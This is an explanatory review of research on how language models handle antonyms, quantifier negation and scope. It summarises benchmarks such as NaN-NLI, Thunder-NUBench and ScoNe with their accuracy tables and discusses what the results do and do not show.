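BERT, GPT and Llama are contextual models, in which a word's vector depends on the text around it, but their vectors for opposites are still close together. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) cites later work that found this problem even after training designed to make the vectors better for comparing or retrieving texts.

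Early text-generating models also did badly when asked about antonyms directly. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) asked models to classify 2,000 word pairs as synonyms or antonyms. Half the pairs were of each kind, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 49.0% |
| GPT-3 | 50.1% |
| InstructGPT | 68.7% |
| InstructGPT, with both terms defined in the prompt | 78.0% |
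| BERT, fine-tuned on the task in an earlier study | 92.5% |

Truong and colleagues concluded that models do not learn this distinction from predicting the next word and need explicit training. But GPT-J had learned some antonyms. When they asked it to complete "Greed is an antonym of", its five most likely answers included "altruism", "self-sacrifice" and "self-denial". It did worse on "finale", for which it suggested "last" and "finality". The answers for "greed" show that part of the problem was the question format. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, did much better.

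These results come from older models. In a small trial, Truong and colleagues found that ChatGPT did well on difficult examples from their tests, and they warned that their findings might not hold for newer models.

More recently, Diera and Scherp (2026) looked for antonymy inside the network. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, they put pairs of words into neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together". They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses only the model's internal values, to label the relation between the two words as synonym, antonym, more general term, more specific term or unrelated. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs. The table gives the probe's accuracy at the best layer of each model.

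| Relation | Pythia (70M) | GPT-2 (124M) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| Synonyms | 49% | 54% | 74% |

Antonymy was the easiest of the four meaningful relations to identify in all three models, although opposites are hard to separate by cosine similarity. Spelling may have helped, because the pairs came from WordNet, a lexical database that lists many antonyms that differ by a prefix, such as "able" and "unable". The result also doesn't show that Llama uses this information to answer questions. When Diera and Scherp altered the internal features linked to a relation, they measured the effect on the probe, not on the model's output.

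Contextual models may learn antonyms so well because opposites often appear in the same sentence, as in "hot and cold water". Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, measured this in 17.7 million sentences of American English. Their score compares the observed number of sentences with the number expected by chance in each of four cases (both words present, only the first, only the second, or neither) and adds the results.

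G² = 2 × Σ O × log(O/E)

A higher score means a stronger link between the two words.

| Adjective pairs | Average G² | Pairs that co-occur significantly | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 2,309 | 97% | 14 words |
| Synonyms | 120 | 76% | 17 words |
| Unrelated | 9 | 36% | 25 words |

A few very strongly linked pairs can raise an average like this, but the pattern also held for nouns, verbs and adverbs. Antonym pairs also tend to appear in a fixed order, and the more common word comes first slightly more often.

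Ordinary text therefore gives a model two kinds of evidence about opposites. Opposites appear near similar words, which makes them look alike, but they also appear together unusually often, which can identify them as a pair. A model that predicts words from a whole passage can learn from both. Cao and colleagues warn that relying on how often words appear together could be a shortcut. A model may complete "the opposite of hot is" with "cold" because the two words so often occur together, without having learned that nothing can be both hot and cold.

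Studies from 2026 have given mixed results on antonyms. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) found that an older type of model, which has one fixed vector per word, did better on antonymy than three contextual models. The paper suggests that this is because antonymy depends on the particular word as well as its meaning, and fixed vectors preserve a word's identity well. "Hot", for example, pairs with "cold" and not with "chill". *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026) tested language models on pairs of dictionary definitions and found that they did poorly overall. Simpler baseline systems generally did better, but several language models beat the neural baseline on antonymy.

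### Thunder-NUBench

A model may recognise that "cold" is the opposite of "hot" and still wrongly accept it as the negation. So and colleagues test this with 1,261 multiple-choice questions in Thunder-NUBench. Each question gives a sentence and asks for its full negation, which the paper calls standard negation. One sentence states that chromosome 2 is the second-largest human chromosome and spans more than 242 million base pairs. In shortened form, the options are:

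- **Full negation:** it isn't the second-largest.
- **Local negation:** it is the second-largest but doesn't span more than 242 million base pairs.
- **Contradiction:** it is the smallest.
- **Paraphrase:** it is the second-biggest, with over 242 million base pairs.

"The smallest" conflicts with "the second-largest" but is too strong to be its negation, because a chromosome that isn't the second-largest could be the third-largest. The local negation also conflicts with the original. A model that only checked for conflict could rule out the paraphrase but couldn't choose among the other three sentences.

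The table shows how often models chose each option when they received step-by-step instructions but no worked examples. The figures for wrong options are calculated from the paper's error rates, as a percentage of all questions.

| Model | Full negation (correct) | Local negation | Contradiction | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.6% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.2% | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0% |
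| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.5% | 12.1% | 1.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 10.2% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 76.1% | 18.9% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.6% | 20.1% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), instruction-tuned | 51.4% | 34.7% | 7.2% | 6.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.5 percent. The models' main problem was scope. They chose a sentence with "not" in the wrong clause far more often than one with an antonym or another incompatible word.

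Eleven people, all native or highly proficient speakers of English, answered 50 of the questions with the same instructions. They averaged 78 percent, with individual scores from 58 to 96. GPT-4.1 scored above that average, though the comparison is rough because there were so few participants. The test also requires applying the rules of formal logic to sentences with several clauses.

Detailed instructions stating such rules in the prompt raised GPT-4.1 mini's score to 90.2 percent, from 75.7 percent with only a short definition of standard negation. On sentences with several main clauses, the instructions reduced how often it chose the local negation from 51 percent of the time to 17 percent. The model had no further training in between, so a lack of training examples cannot fully explain its lower score with the short definition.

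Worked examples had less effect on the confusion with contradictions than on the confusion with local negations. When GPT-4o mini received the short definition and no examples, it chose 247 local negations and 115 contradictions. With ten examples, it chose 136 local negations and 122 contradictions. The model seems to have learned where to put the "not" without learning that an incompatible statement can be too strong to be the negation.

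So and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models on 3,772 sentences paired with their full negations and tested them in two ways. In the first, the model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability as a continuation of the prompt. By this method, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, given the short definition, chose contradictions for about 13 percent of questions before fine-tuning and 3 percent afterwards. In the second, the model had to answer with a letter, and the share fell only from about 9 to 5 percent. Fine-tuning may have made sentences worded like the training examples more probable without teaching the distinction equally well.

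Some of the contradiction options change a number or a name instead of using an antonym, so the contradiction score is not purely a test of antonyms. GPT-4o drafted these options from a prompt in which So and colleagues wrongly gave "Some people are dying" as a contradiction of "All people are dying", when the first follows from the second. However, people reviewed every option and edited or deleted about one in ten of the contradictions and paraphrases.

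### GPT-5.2 and false statements about grammar

Thunder-NUBench has models choose between a negation and a contradiction. In a French study from 2026, Catalán Gris and Gerdes, in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, instead tested whether a false statement is easier to detect in one form than in the other. They took 235 true statements from 11 articles on syntax and made two false versions of each:

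- **True:** In Warlpiri, all intransitive verbs combine with an absolutive subject.
- **Simple negation:** In Warlpiri, intransitive verbs do not combine with an absolutive subject.
- **Semantic contradiction:** In Warlpiri, all intransitive verbs combine with an ergative subject.

(Warlpiri is an Australian language, and absolutive and ergative are grammatical cases.) A program inserted the simple negations. Language models were told to avoid words such as "no" and "not" when writing the contradictions, and the researchers reviewed the contradictions.

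GPT-5.2 judged each statement true or false. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

| | Simple negation | Semantic contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| False statements rejected | 209 of 235 (89.0%) | 217 of 235 (92.3%) |
| True statements accepted | 121 of 235 (51.5%) | 122 of 235 (52.0%) |
| Overall accuracy | 70.2% | 72.1% |

An explicit "not" did not make false statements easier to reject. The difference was eight false statements, which could well be chance, and Catalán Gris and Gerdes did not test it for significance. The result was similar when they showed GPT-5.2 a true and a false statement side by side. It preferred the true statement in 78 to 81 percent of pairs when the false one was a contradiction and in 73 to 77 percent when it was a simple negation, depending on the order of the statements.

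The low overall accuracy has little to do with negation. GPT-5.2 rejected almost half of the true statements, which Catalán Gris and Gerdes attribute more to caution than to a lack of knowledge.

They suggest that contradictions may be easier because an antonym changes a sentence's position in the model's vector space more than a single "not" does. They did not measure this, and the evidence that opposites have similar vectors casts doubt on it.

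The Warlpiri example also shows that the two forms are hard to compare fairly. The true statement begins with "all", which the simple negation leaves out. If half of the verbs took an absolutive subject, the statement and its simple negation would both be false. The contradictory of the statement is "Not all intransitive verbs combine with an absolutive subject". So in this example the study compares two contraries, one with "not" and one without.

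### Other tests with minimal pairs

A minimal pair for this comparison would either add "not" or replace a word with its antonym. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) sensibly uses separate sets of sentences for the two changes, but the example in its prompt for negated sentences adds "not" and also changes an adjective. In the first sentence, fans adored an artist for her "captivating" performances. In the second, they did not adore her because of her "underwhelming" performances. If a model's vectors for these two sentences are far apart, "underwhelming" may be the reason as much as "not".

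*For What Reason?* (2026) combines negative verbs with explicit negation. Its basic sentences use "so" to signal "able" and "yet" to signal "unable", and a negative verb reverses the pattern. For example, "She trained hard, so she was able to finish" becomes "She neglected her training, so she was unable to finish". Adding "did not" before "neglect" usually reverses the pattern again. A model must therefore combine the verb's meaning with the "not", which a search for negative words cannot do. The dataset is small, with 130 generated pairs for training the probes and 30 checked pairs for testing.

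Petcu and colleagues apply the distinction to search. Each test has two documents and two queries that differ only in negation, and a model succeeds only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. Their examples cover negative verbs and antonyms as separate types, so researchers can score each on its own. However, GPT-4o mini generated the examples, and people who checked a sample judged the documents relevant to the queries only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

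### Where an antonym is good enough

"Cold" implies "not hot", so an antonym is good enough when the task is to find a conflict. If a report calls a policy a failure, a fact-checking program should reject the claim that the policy was a success. An antonym is also good enough when the task is to generate a sentence that conflicts with an original, so NegVerse's filter had some reason to accept "They remained indifferent" as a counterpart to "They remained loyal".

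Inferring "cold" from "not hot" is a mistake. If a model summarises "The patient's blood pressure is not high" as "The patient has low blood pressure", it adds a medical problem that the original doesn't mention. A search for hotels that are not expensive should include mid-priced ones as well as cheap ones. In training data for inference, "The soup is not hot" followed by "The soup is cold" should be labelled "neutral", because the label "entailment" would teach the model to make this mistake.

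Polite understatement is an exception. When a customer writes "I am not happy with the repair", a summary that calls the customer "unhappy" is more useful than one that allows for a neutral mood.

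## Never, none of, no and without

Unlike antonyms, "never", "none of", "no" and "without" give a search program a negative word to look for. They belong to a small set that rarely gains a member. Tan and Blanco consider finding a negation cue much easier than interpreting it, and cite a 2012 system that used traditional machine learning and found cues with an F1 score of 91. NegVerse's detector also caught "never" and "none of".

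These words are harder to interpret because most of them do more than negate. "None" also expresses a quantity, and "never" refers to time. "Without" negates only the phrase that follows it. A reader has to work out the scope of the negation and then combine it with the number of people or occasions.

### What follows from each sentence

| Sentence | What must be true | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
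| None of the kids slept. | Every kid stayed awake. | why they stayed awake |
| Not all of the kids slept. | At least one kid stayed awake. | whether any of them slept |
| She never slept. | She did not sleep at any time in the period. | which period the speaker means |
| He left without sleeping. | He left, and he had not slept before that. | whether he slept later |

The first two sentences contain nearly the same words, but a single sleeping kid makes the first false and leaves the second true if another kid is awake. In logical notation, where ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one" and ¬ means "not", they are:

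- None of the kids slept: ∀x (Kid(x) → ¬Slept(x))
- Not all of the kids slept: ∃x (Kid(x) ∧ ¬Slept(x))

Petcu and colleagues use formulas of the same two shapes for "Every man didn't win" and "Some man didn't win". The first sentence is a poor test item because it is ambiguous in the same way as "Everybody didn't leave". "None of the men won" has only one reading.

Someone who says "Not all of the kids slept" usually suggests that some of them did, though this doesn't strictly follow. "Some" can also be read in two ways, and *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes "some and possibly all" from "some but not all". Writers of inference tests have to decide whether to label the strict reading or the everyday one as correct.

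Negative words can also reverse the direction of an inference. "The kids slept soundly" entails "The kids slept", but "None of the kids slept" entails "None of the kids slept soundly". "Never" and "without" work the same way. Someone who never drinks wine never drinks red wine, and someone who left without eating left without eating breakfast. "Few" does too. In an example from *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), if few people in Amsterdam ride a bike to work, then few ride a heavy bike to work. Linguists call such words downward monotone.

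"Rarely" and "few" are less clear than "never" and "none". A standard definition counts "Few kids slept" as true if the number who slept is below some small threshold that depends on the context. Zero is below any such threshold, so the sentence could be true even if no kid slept. But Truong and colleagues classify "rarely" and "seldom" as having a positive meaning, so that "She rarely slept" implies that she sometimes did. Most speakers would probably agree with them, but the two accounts differ on whether "She never slept" contradicts "She rarely slept".

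"Not only" and "in no time" do not negate the main statement, so the kids did sleep in both "Not only the kids slept" and "The kids fell asleep in no time". A program can detect "not" or "no" in these sentences and still wrongly conclude that the kids stayed awake.

### NaN-NLI

In 2022, Truong and colleagues built a test called NaN-NLI from sentences like these. They took 48 premises from the Cambridge Grammar and wrote about five hypotheses for each, changing as few words as possible. Of the 258 resulting pairs, 117 are contradictions, 97 are entailments and 44 are neutral.

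About 97 percent of the pairs have non-verbal negation in the premise. In most of these premises the negative word is still "not", but it modifies a quantity, an adverb or a phrase rather than the verb. Nearly half of the hypotheses contain verbal negation, about a quarter contain non-verbal negation, and a third contain none.

The main model, RoBERTa fine-tuned on MultiNLI, had an F1 score of 0.86 on MultiNLI's own negated pairs, 0.68 on the pairs that Hossain and colleagues had made by adding "not" to the main verb, and 0.58 on NaN-NLI. Fine-tuning on the pairs with the added "not" raised the NaN-NLI score to 0.63. A version of RoBERTa trained on extra text with negations, including words such as "nobody", scored 0.61 on NaN-NLI without those pairs and 0.62 with them.

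Under a stricter measure, a premise counts as solved only if the model labels all its hypotheses correctly. The four versions solved 12 to 14 of the 48 premises.

Most of RoBERTa's mistakes on NaN-NLI were false entailments, whereas the negative words in MultiNLI encourage models to answer "contradiction". Truong and colleagues point to another tendency learned from the same training data, treating two sentences with nearly the same words as an entailment. The two sentences in every NaN-NLI pair have nearly the same words.

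The table shows how often RoBERTa mislabeled each construction after both rounds of fine-tuning. This version had the best F1 score.

| Construction | Example | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| "not" with a quantity | not all, not one, not many | 55.9% |
| "not" with a negative prefix | not unattractive | 42.3% |
| "no", "never", "rarely" and similar words | They were friends in no time. | 33.3% |
| "not" with a word of degree | not very confident | 30.0% |
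| "not even" and "not only" | Not even Ed approved of the plan. | 26.1% |
| "not" in a clause without a verb | someone not afraid of taking risks | 7.7% |
| "not" with a prepositional phrase | Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed. | 6.7% |
| "not" in a contrast | not on Friday but on Saturday | 0% |
| "not that" | not that you'll need them | 0% |

The percentages are rough because each construction has few pairs. Even so, quantity stands out as the main difficulty, with the F1 score falling to 0.49 on the 133 pairs that combine negation with a quantity or a degree. Part of the problem was finding the point at which a statement becomes false. For the premise "Not one, not two, but three of them made the mistake", the model correctly labelled "More than two of them made the mistake" an entailment. It gave the same label to "More than three of them made the mistake", which is false.

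Prepositional phrases may have been easy because a model can ignore the negation in them and still answer correctly. For example, a model that ignores the "not" in "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed" will still conclude that she felt betrayed.

Truong and colleagues also broke the scores down by the type of negation in each pair. Scores were almost the same for hypotheses with verbal negation (0.58) and non-verbal negation (0.57). They differed more between analytic cues, which only negate, and synthetic cues such as "nothing". When the cue was in the hypothesis, the score was 0.60 for analytic cues and 0.41 for synthetic ones. When it was in the premise, the scores were 0.59 and 0.45. Only about 34 hypotheses contain a synthetic cue, so the gap for hypotheses is imprecise. But it fits the results for quantities, since "nothing" and "no one" each combine a negation with a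 quantity.

Some of the labels are debatable. The test treats "I found his story wholly not convincing" as contradicting "I found his story not wholly convincing". This follows the everyday reading, in which "not wholly" suggests "partly". On a strict reading, the two sentences are compatible, because a story that is not convincing at all is also not wholly convincing. In another pair, the premise says that a company was in the top ten "not two years ago", and the hypothesis says it was there one year ago. Truong and colleagues count "contradiction" as correct and RoBERTa's answer, "neutral", as a mistake. But both sentences would be true if the company had stayed in the top ten for another year.

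Larger models did better once developers trained them to follow instructions. In 2023, Truong and colleagues tested text-generating models on NaN-NLI without giving them any examples. GPT-3 labelled 46.9 percent of the pairs correctly, hardly more than the 45.3 percent it would have scored by always answering "contradiction". InstructGPT scored 64.7 percent, and 68.2 percent when the prompt mentioned that the question required reasoning about negation.

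Further pre-training has improved the small encoder-only models only slightly. Tan and Blanco trained RoBERTa on their NegCue corpus in 2026 and then on MultiNLI. With contradiction and neutral merged into one label, the resulting model's F1 score was 0.709, compared with 0.670 for ordinary RoBERTa. It solved 13 of the 48 premises, while ordinary RoBERTa solved 12. Three of the four versions from 2022 had already scored between 0.718 and 0.741 on the merged labels.

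### This is not a Dataset

NaN-NLI is too small to train a model on. *This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) contains 381,300 sentences, about two thirds of them negated. A program generated them by putting facts from WordNet, such as that a bill (a beak) is part of a bird, into affirmative and negative templates, as in "Bills may be part of birds" and "Bills are never part of birds". It then replaced one of the words with an unrelated one, called a distractor, as in "Bills may be part of human bodies".

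The program used the template and the fact to label each sentence true or false. Two native speakers judged 220 of the sentences and agreed with the labels for about 90 percent. One speaker found only 20 percent of the sentences plausible, and the other 46 percent. "Officers are not members of laws in any context" is grammatical, but nobody is likely to say it. The odd wording makes a model less likely to have memorised the answers, but it also makes the test less like ordinary use.

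The models had to answer "True" or "False" without seeing any examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four kinds of sentence, with the usual right answer in brackets.

| Model | Bills are part of birds (true) | Bills are never part of birds (false) | Bills are part of human bodies (false) | Bills are never part of human bodies (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (65B) | 96.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 99.3 |
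| Vicuna (13B) | 83.1 | 85.1 | 78.0 | 2.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 86.1 | 96.1 | 94.6 | 6.2 |

LLaMA answered "True" to almost everything. Flan-T5 did well on affirmative sentences, so it had learned many of the facts, but it answered "False" to almost every sentence with a negation. "False" is right for "Bills are never part of birds" and wrong for "Bills are never part of human bodies". Flan-T5 scored 96.1 percent on the first kind of negated sentence, so a test with only that kind would have made it appear to understand negation very well.

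Sentences about antonyms confirm this. Flan-T5 accepted only 22 to 26 percent of true negated statements about them, for example that expenditure and income are not synonyms. It reliably responded to the negative word, but with a fixed answer rather than an inference.

### What fine-tuning taught the model

García-Ferrero and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 268,505 of the sentences. If two thirds of these were negated, as in the whole dataset, the training set had about 179,000 negated sentences. On facts that had not appeared in training, Vicuna's accuracy rose to 95.7 percent and Flan-T5's to 94.1 percent.

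To find out what Vicuna had learned, García-Ferrero and colleagues trained separate versions on the affirmative sentences plus one type of negation at a time. The table shows accuracy on negated test sentences. Their example of non-verbal negation is "In no context lectures may be part of courses", and their example of synthetic negation uses "never".

| Trained on affirmative sentences and | Verbal ("not") | Non-verbal ("in no context") | Synthetic ("never") |
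|---|---|---|---|
| no negations | 6.2% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| verbal negation | 95.5% | 79.5% | 95.6% |
| non-verbal negation | 94.9% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| synthetic negation | 94.8% | 44.5% | 96.0% |

When its training data contained no negations, Vicuna treated negated sentences as affirmative and got nearly all of them wrong. Training on "not" carried over fully to "never" and partly to phrases such as "in no context". Training on "never" carried over to "not", but the model still got most sentences with phrases such as "in no context" wrong. One possible reason is that the model learned to detect negative words only next to the verb, where "not" and "never" both appear in these templates. "In no context" comes at the beginning or end of the sentence.

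Transfer was worse between kinds of fact. García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Vicuna on one of their 11 patterns at a time, such as synonyms or parts and wholes, and tested it on the other 10. Training on a single pattern was never enough for the model to succeed on all the others, and transfer to and from the antonym patterns failed. The researchers conclude that the model relied on repeated structures in the data rather than understanding negation.

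The antonym patterns make this kind of shortcut easy. According to the dataset's summary of its labels, affirmative sentences in these patterns are false and negated ones are true, with or without a distractor. A model trained only on these sentences can therefore label the negated ones correctly by answering "True" whenever a sentence contains a negative word, without using any of the facts. In the other patterns, the same rule gives the wrong answer whenever the sentence negates a true statement.

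Under the coverage explanation, the variety of examples matters more than their number. A model trained on tens of thousands of negated sentences can still learn a rule that works only for one phrase or one kind of fact. A training set needs negation cues in different positions, and both true and false sentences with each cue.

### Negations that leave the answer unchanged

A model can also do well on a test by ignoring negative words, if they make no difference in enough of the sentences. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) measures this with 1,202 sets of six inference questions. The questions in a set differ in how many negations they contain and whether each one affects the answer. Nearly all the negations use "not", so it tests scope in general rather than "never" or "none of".

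The model has to predict whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. In one set, the premise mentions a horse and the hypothesis mentions a racehorse. "He fell off a horse" does not entail "He fell off a racehorse", but "He did not fall off a horse" entails "He did not fall off a racehorse". The examples in the table are shortened premises.

| Negations | Premise | InstructGPT | DeBERTa | DeBERTa, trained on single negations |
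|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | He fell off a horse. | 99% | 82.0% | 96.2% |
| One, no effect | He did not fear anything until he fell off a horse. | 97% | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Two, no effect | He, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse. | 98% | 81.5% | 99.5% |
| Two that cancel out | There is no way he did not fall off a horse. | 89% | 91.0% | 8.9% |
| One that matters | He did not fall off a horse. | 69% | 5.0% | 100% |
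| One that matters, one that doesn't | He did not fall off a horse, but the event was not important. | 43% | 5.0% | 100% |

A program that deleted every negation would score 100 percent on the first four rows and 0 on the last two, for an average of 67 percent. DeBERTa, an encoder-only model fine-tuned on general inference data, came close to this pattern. InstructGPT averaged 82 percent with its best prompt, which included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Despite this average, it did badly on the questions in which one negation changes the answer.

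The results in the last column are more encouraging. She et al. gave DeBERTa further training on an older dataset in which a single "not" reverses the inference. It then solved both kinds of question with one relevant negation, and it usually left the answer unchanged when the negation was irrelevant. So it had not just learned to reverse the answer at every "not". But it hadn't learned that two negations can cancel out, and its score on questions where they do collapsed. After training on ScoNe's own examples, it scored 100 percent on all six kinds of question.

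The question format was also part of InstructGPT's problem, as it handled the scope of a negation better in a story than in a logic question. She and her colleagues wrote 74 sets of three unfinished stories. In one set, Glen learns that his new school requires a calculus course. He is a fan of learning maths in one version, is not a fan in another, and "isn't just a fan" but obsessive in the third. InstructGPT wrote a sensible continuation 92 percent of the time without examples and 95 percent with them.

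The newer scores on ScoNe come from small models. In 2026, Tan and Blanco tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which scored 53.4 percent as released and 64.4 percent after further pre-training on affixal cues. BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 62.8 and 64.4 percent. All four scores are below the 67 percent that a model would get by ignoring every negation.

BERT and RoBERTa probably ignored the negation. Both scored 6 percent on the older dataset's negated questions, in which one "not" affects the answer, although guessing would give about 50 percent. If RoBERTa also scored 6 percent on the last two rows of the ScoNe table, it must have averaged about 94 percent on the other four to reach 64.4 overall. Llama seems more likely to have been guessing, since it scored close to 50 percent on the older dataset both before and after the extra training.

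### Finding a cue and finding its scope

In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested the two steps separately on review sentences with "not", "no" or "n't". They gave each model ten worked examples and no instructions, so it had to infer the task. One task was to extract the cue, and the other was to show the scope of a cue that was already marked.

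Qwen3, with 4 billion parameters, extracted the correct cue in 64 percent of the sentences. It copied out the correct scope in 76 percent, but named the last word of the scope correctly in only 33 percent. When it had to mark each token with a 1 or a 0, it got no sentence right. The low score for cues is surprising for such common words, and may reflect trouble working out the task from examples more than trouble recognising "not". The scope results show that a model can identify the scope correctly in one answer format and fail in another.

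The difference between the two steps was clearer inside the network. Yanaka and Yamamoto extracted a list of numbers that summarised what the model had picked up from the examples, then inserted it while the model processed a new sentence without examples. With this list, the model found the right cue in 80 to 90 percent of the sentences it had solved with examples. It found the right scope at best half the time. The models seem to have a reusable procedure for finding a cue, but a much weaker one for finding its scope.

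Small models can now draw the inference when the sentence is simple. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, tested pairs such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA". Qwen3, with 8 billion parameters, was almost always right. Doan and colleagues describe the task with a short formula:

r = m × p₁ × p₂

Here m is 1 if the two sentences describe the same event and 0 if they don't, and each p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The second sentence is true if r is +1, false if r is −1, and unknown if r is 0. For the pair about John, r = 1 × (−1) × (+1) = −1, so the second sentence is false. The internal pattern that Doan and colleagues linked to this comparison also worked when they replaced "did not" with "never".

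Doan and colleagues acknowledge that "No one visited PlaceA" does not fit the formula. Its subject is "no one" rather than "John", so m is 0 and the predicted answer is "unknown", although the sentence rules out a visit by John. To answer correctly, a model must recognise that a statement about everyone applies to each person. Doan and colleagues did not test whether Qwen3 can do this, so the example shows a gap in the account but is not evidence that the model fails.

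The strongest current models can follow much more complicated rules about negation. *Not What You Meant* (2026) describes logic puzzles that are written in ordinary language and have answers that depend on how to read "not". For example, one reading treats anything that cannot be proved as false, while another leaves it undecided. Two frontier models followed the specified reading perfectly on the main test set. The best open model scored between 59 and 74 percent, depending on the reading. The prompts for these puzzles include the rule, whereas a reader of "not all of the kids slept" has to supply it.

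Detecting a non-verbal cue is therefore a good guide to a correct inference only when the cue negates the whole statement and both sentences are about the same people and occasions. It is a poor guide for "not all", "not only" or "in no time". A wrong answer also does not prove that the model overlooked the cue, since Zhou and colleagues found models that respond to a negation internally without changing their answer.

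## The same negation written as a prefix and as "not"

Calling a statement "incorrect" means practically the same thing as calling it "not correct", so an experimenter can use either in a question without changing the right answer. Hasan, Greff and Grissom did this with "incorrect" and "invalid" in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. The 29 models they tested answered correctly 52.3 percent of the time with the prefix and 33.6 percent with "not".

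### One question in two wordings

The benchmark tests simple inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". One prompt says that Savir must be at the party and then asks, "Is it incorrect that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The answer takes three steps:

1. If Savir must be at the party, it is at least probable that he will be there.
2. The statement "it is probable that Savir will be at the party" is therefore correct.
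3. The question asks whether it is incorrect, so the answer is "No".

The other version begins "Is it not correct that". Taken literally, it asks the same thing, and the answer is still "No".

Each model answered 2,400 questions in each wording. In 11 of the 15 templates the conclusion follows from the premises, so the right answer to the negated question is "No". A model that always answered "No" would score 73 percent, and one that always answered "Yes" would score 27 percent.

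| Model | Accuracy with prefix | Accuracy with "not" | "Yes" answers with prefix | "Yes" answers with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (12B) | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 91.5% | 37.2% | 18.1% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 26.1% | 25.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
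| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 54.7% | 59.1% | 31.1% | 17.1% |

Twenty-five models did better with the prefix than with "not". The four exceptions have 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest difference between their two scores is 4.4 points. They mostly gave the same answer whatever the question, so their results are weak evidence of how they process "not".

Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning where a model allowed it, set the GPT-oss models to their lowest reasoning level, and scored only the first word of the answer. The scores therefore measure immediate answers, and some of these models might do better if they could reason first.

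The answer key is less reliable for the four templates in which the conclusion does not follow. "Savir might be at the party" doesn't imply that his attendance is probable, so the benchmark expects "Yes" to "Is it incorrect that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" But the premise doesn't settle whether his attendance is probable, so "No" is also defensible. "Yes" is clearly correct only for the wording "Is it invalid to conclude that". This problem affects the prefix and "not" versions equally, so it can't explain the gap between them.

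### Questions that invite agreement

The main objection is that "Is it not correct that" can also mean "Is it correct that". A lawyer who asks a witness "Is it not correct that you were at the party?" expects the answer "Yes", meaning that the witness was there. A model that read the question this way would be marked wrong whenever it drew the right inference. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and suggest that it confuses the models.

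The "Yes" rates let us check this. The share of conclusions that follow is known, so a model's accuracy and overall "Yes" rate determine how often it said "Yes" to each kind of question. The last two columns below show these calculated rates. The column for plain questions covers all five affirmative wordings in the benchmark, such as "Is it correct that" and "Is it true that".

| Model | Does the conclusion follow? | "Yes" to plain questions | "Yes" with prefix | "Yes" with "not" |
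|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 99% | 13% | 96% |
| | no | 35% | 54% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | yes | 89% | 4% | 81% |
| | no | 13% | 28% | 26% |
| Gemma 4 (12B) | yes | 97% | 4% | 92% |
| | no | 27% | 27% | 30% |

The "Yes" rate rose only where the conclusion follows, almost to the level for plain questions. A general habit of agreeing would have raised it in every row. These three models seem to have drawn the inference and then answered as if the question had no "not". Sonnet's 17.5 percent is far below chance, and about 82 percent of its answers would have been right without the "not".

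A model would produce this pattern if it interpreted the prompt as an invitation to agree, but also if it overlooked the "not". We can't tell which happened from the first word of the answer.

Accuracy was only 29.2 percent on another wording in the benchmark, "Does it not follow that", which also invites agreement. But "Is it not probable that" can invite agreement too, and models scored 56.5 percent on it, about the same as on "Is it incorrect that" (56.0 percent). So neither the ambiguity nor a general failure to process "not" fully explains the results. Hasan and colleagues conclude that models have trouble with "not" specifically in the phrase that asks about the inference. Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is that "Does it not follow" is a stock phrase of debate, while "not probable" is easy to read as a unit meaning "improbable".

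### What "yes" means after a negative question

People are also inconsistent about this. An English speaker who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "Yes" or "No" and mean the same thing. Linguists distinguish languages in which "yes" affirms the positive statement from those in which it confirms the negative one. English usually belongs to the first group and Japanese to the second, where "hai" (yes) after a neutral negative question means "that's right, I don't". German and French each have a separate word for rejecting the negative statement, "doch" in German and "si" in French.

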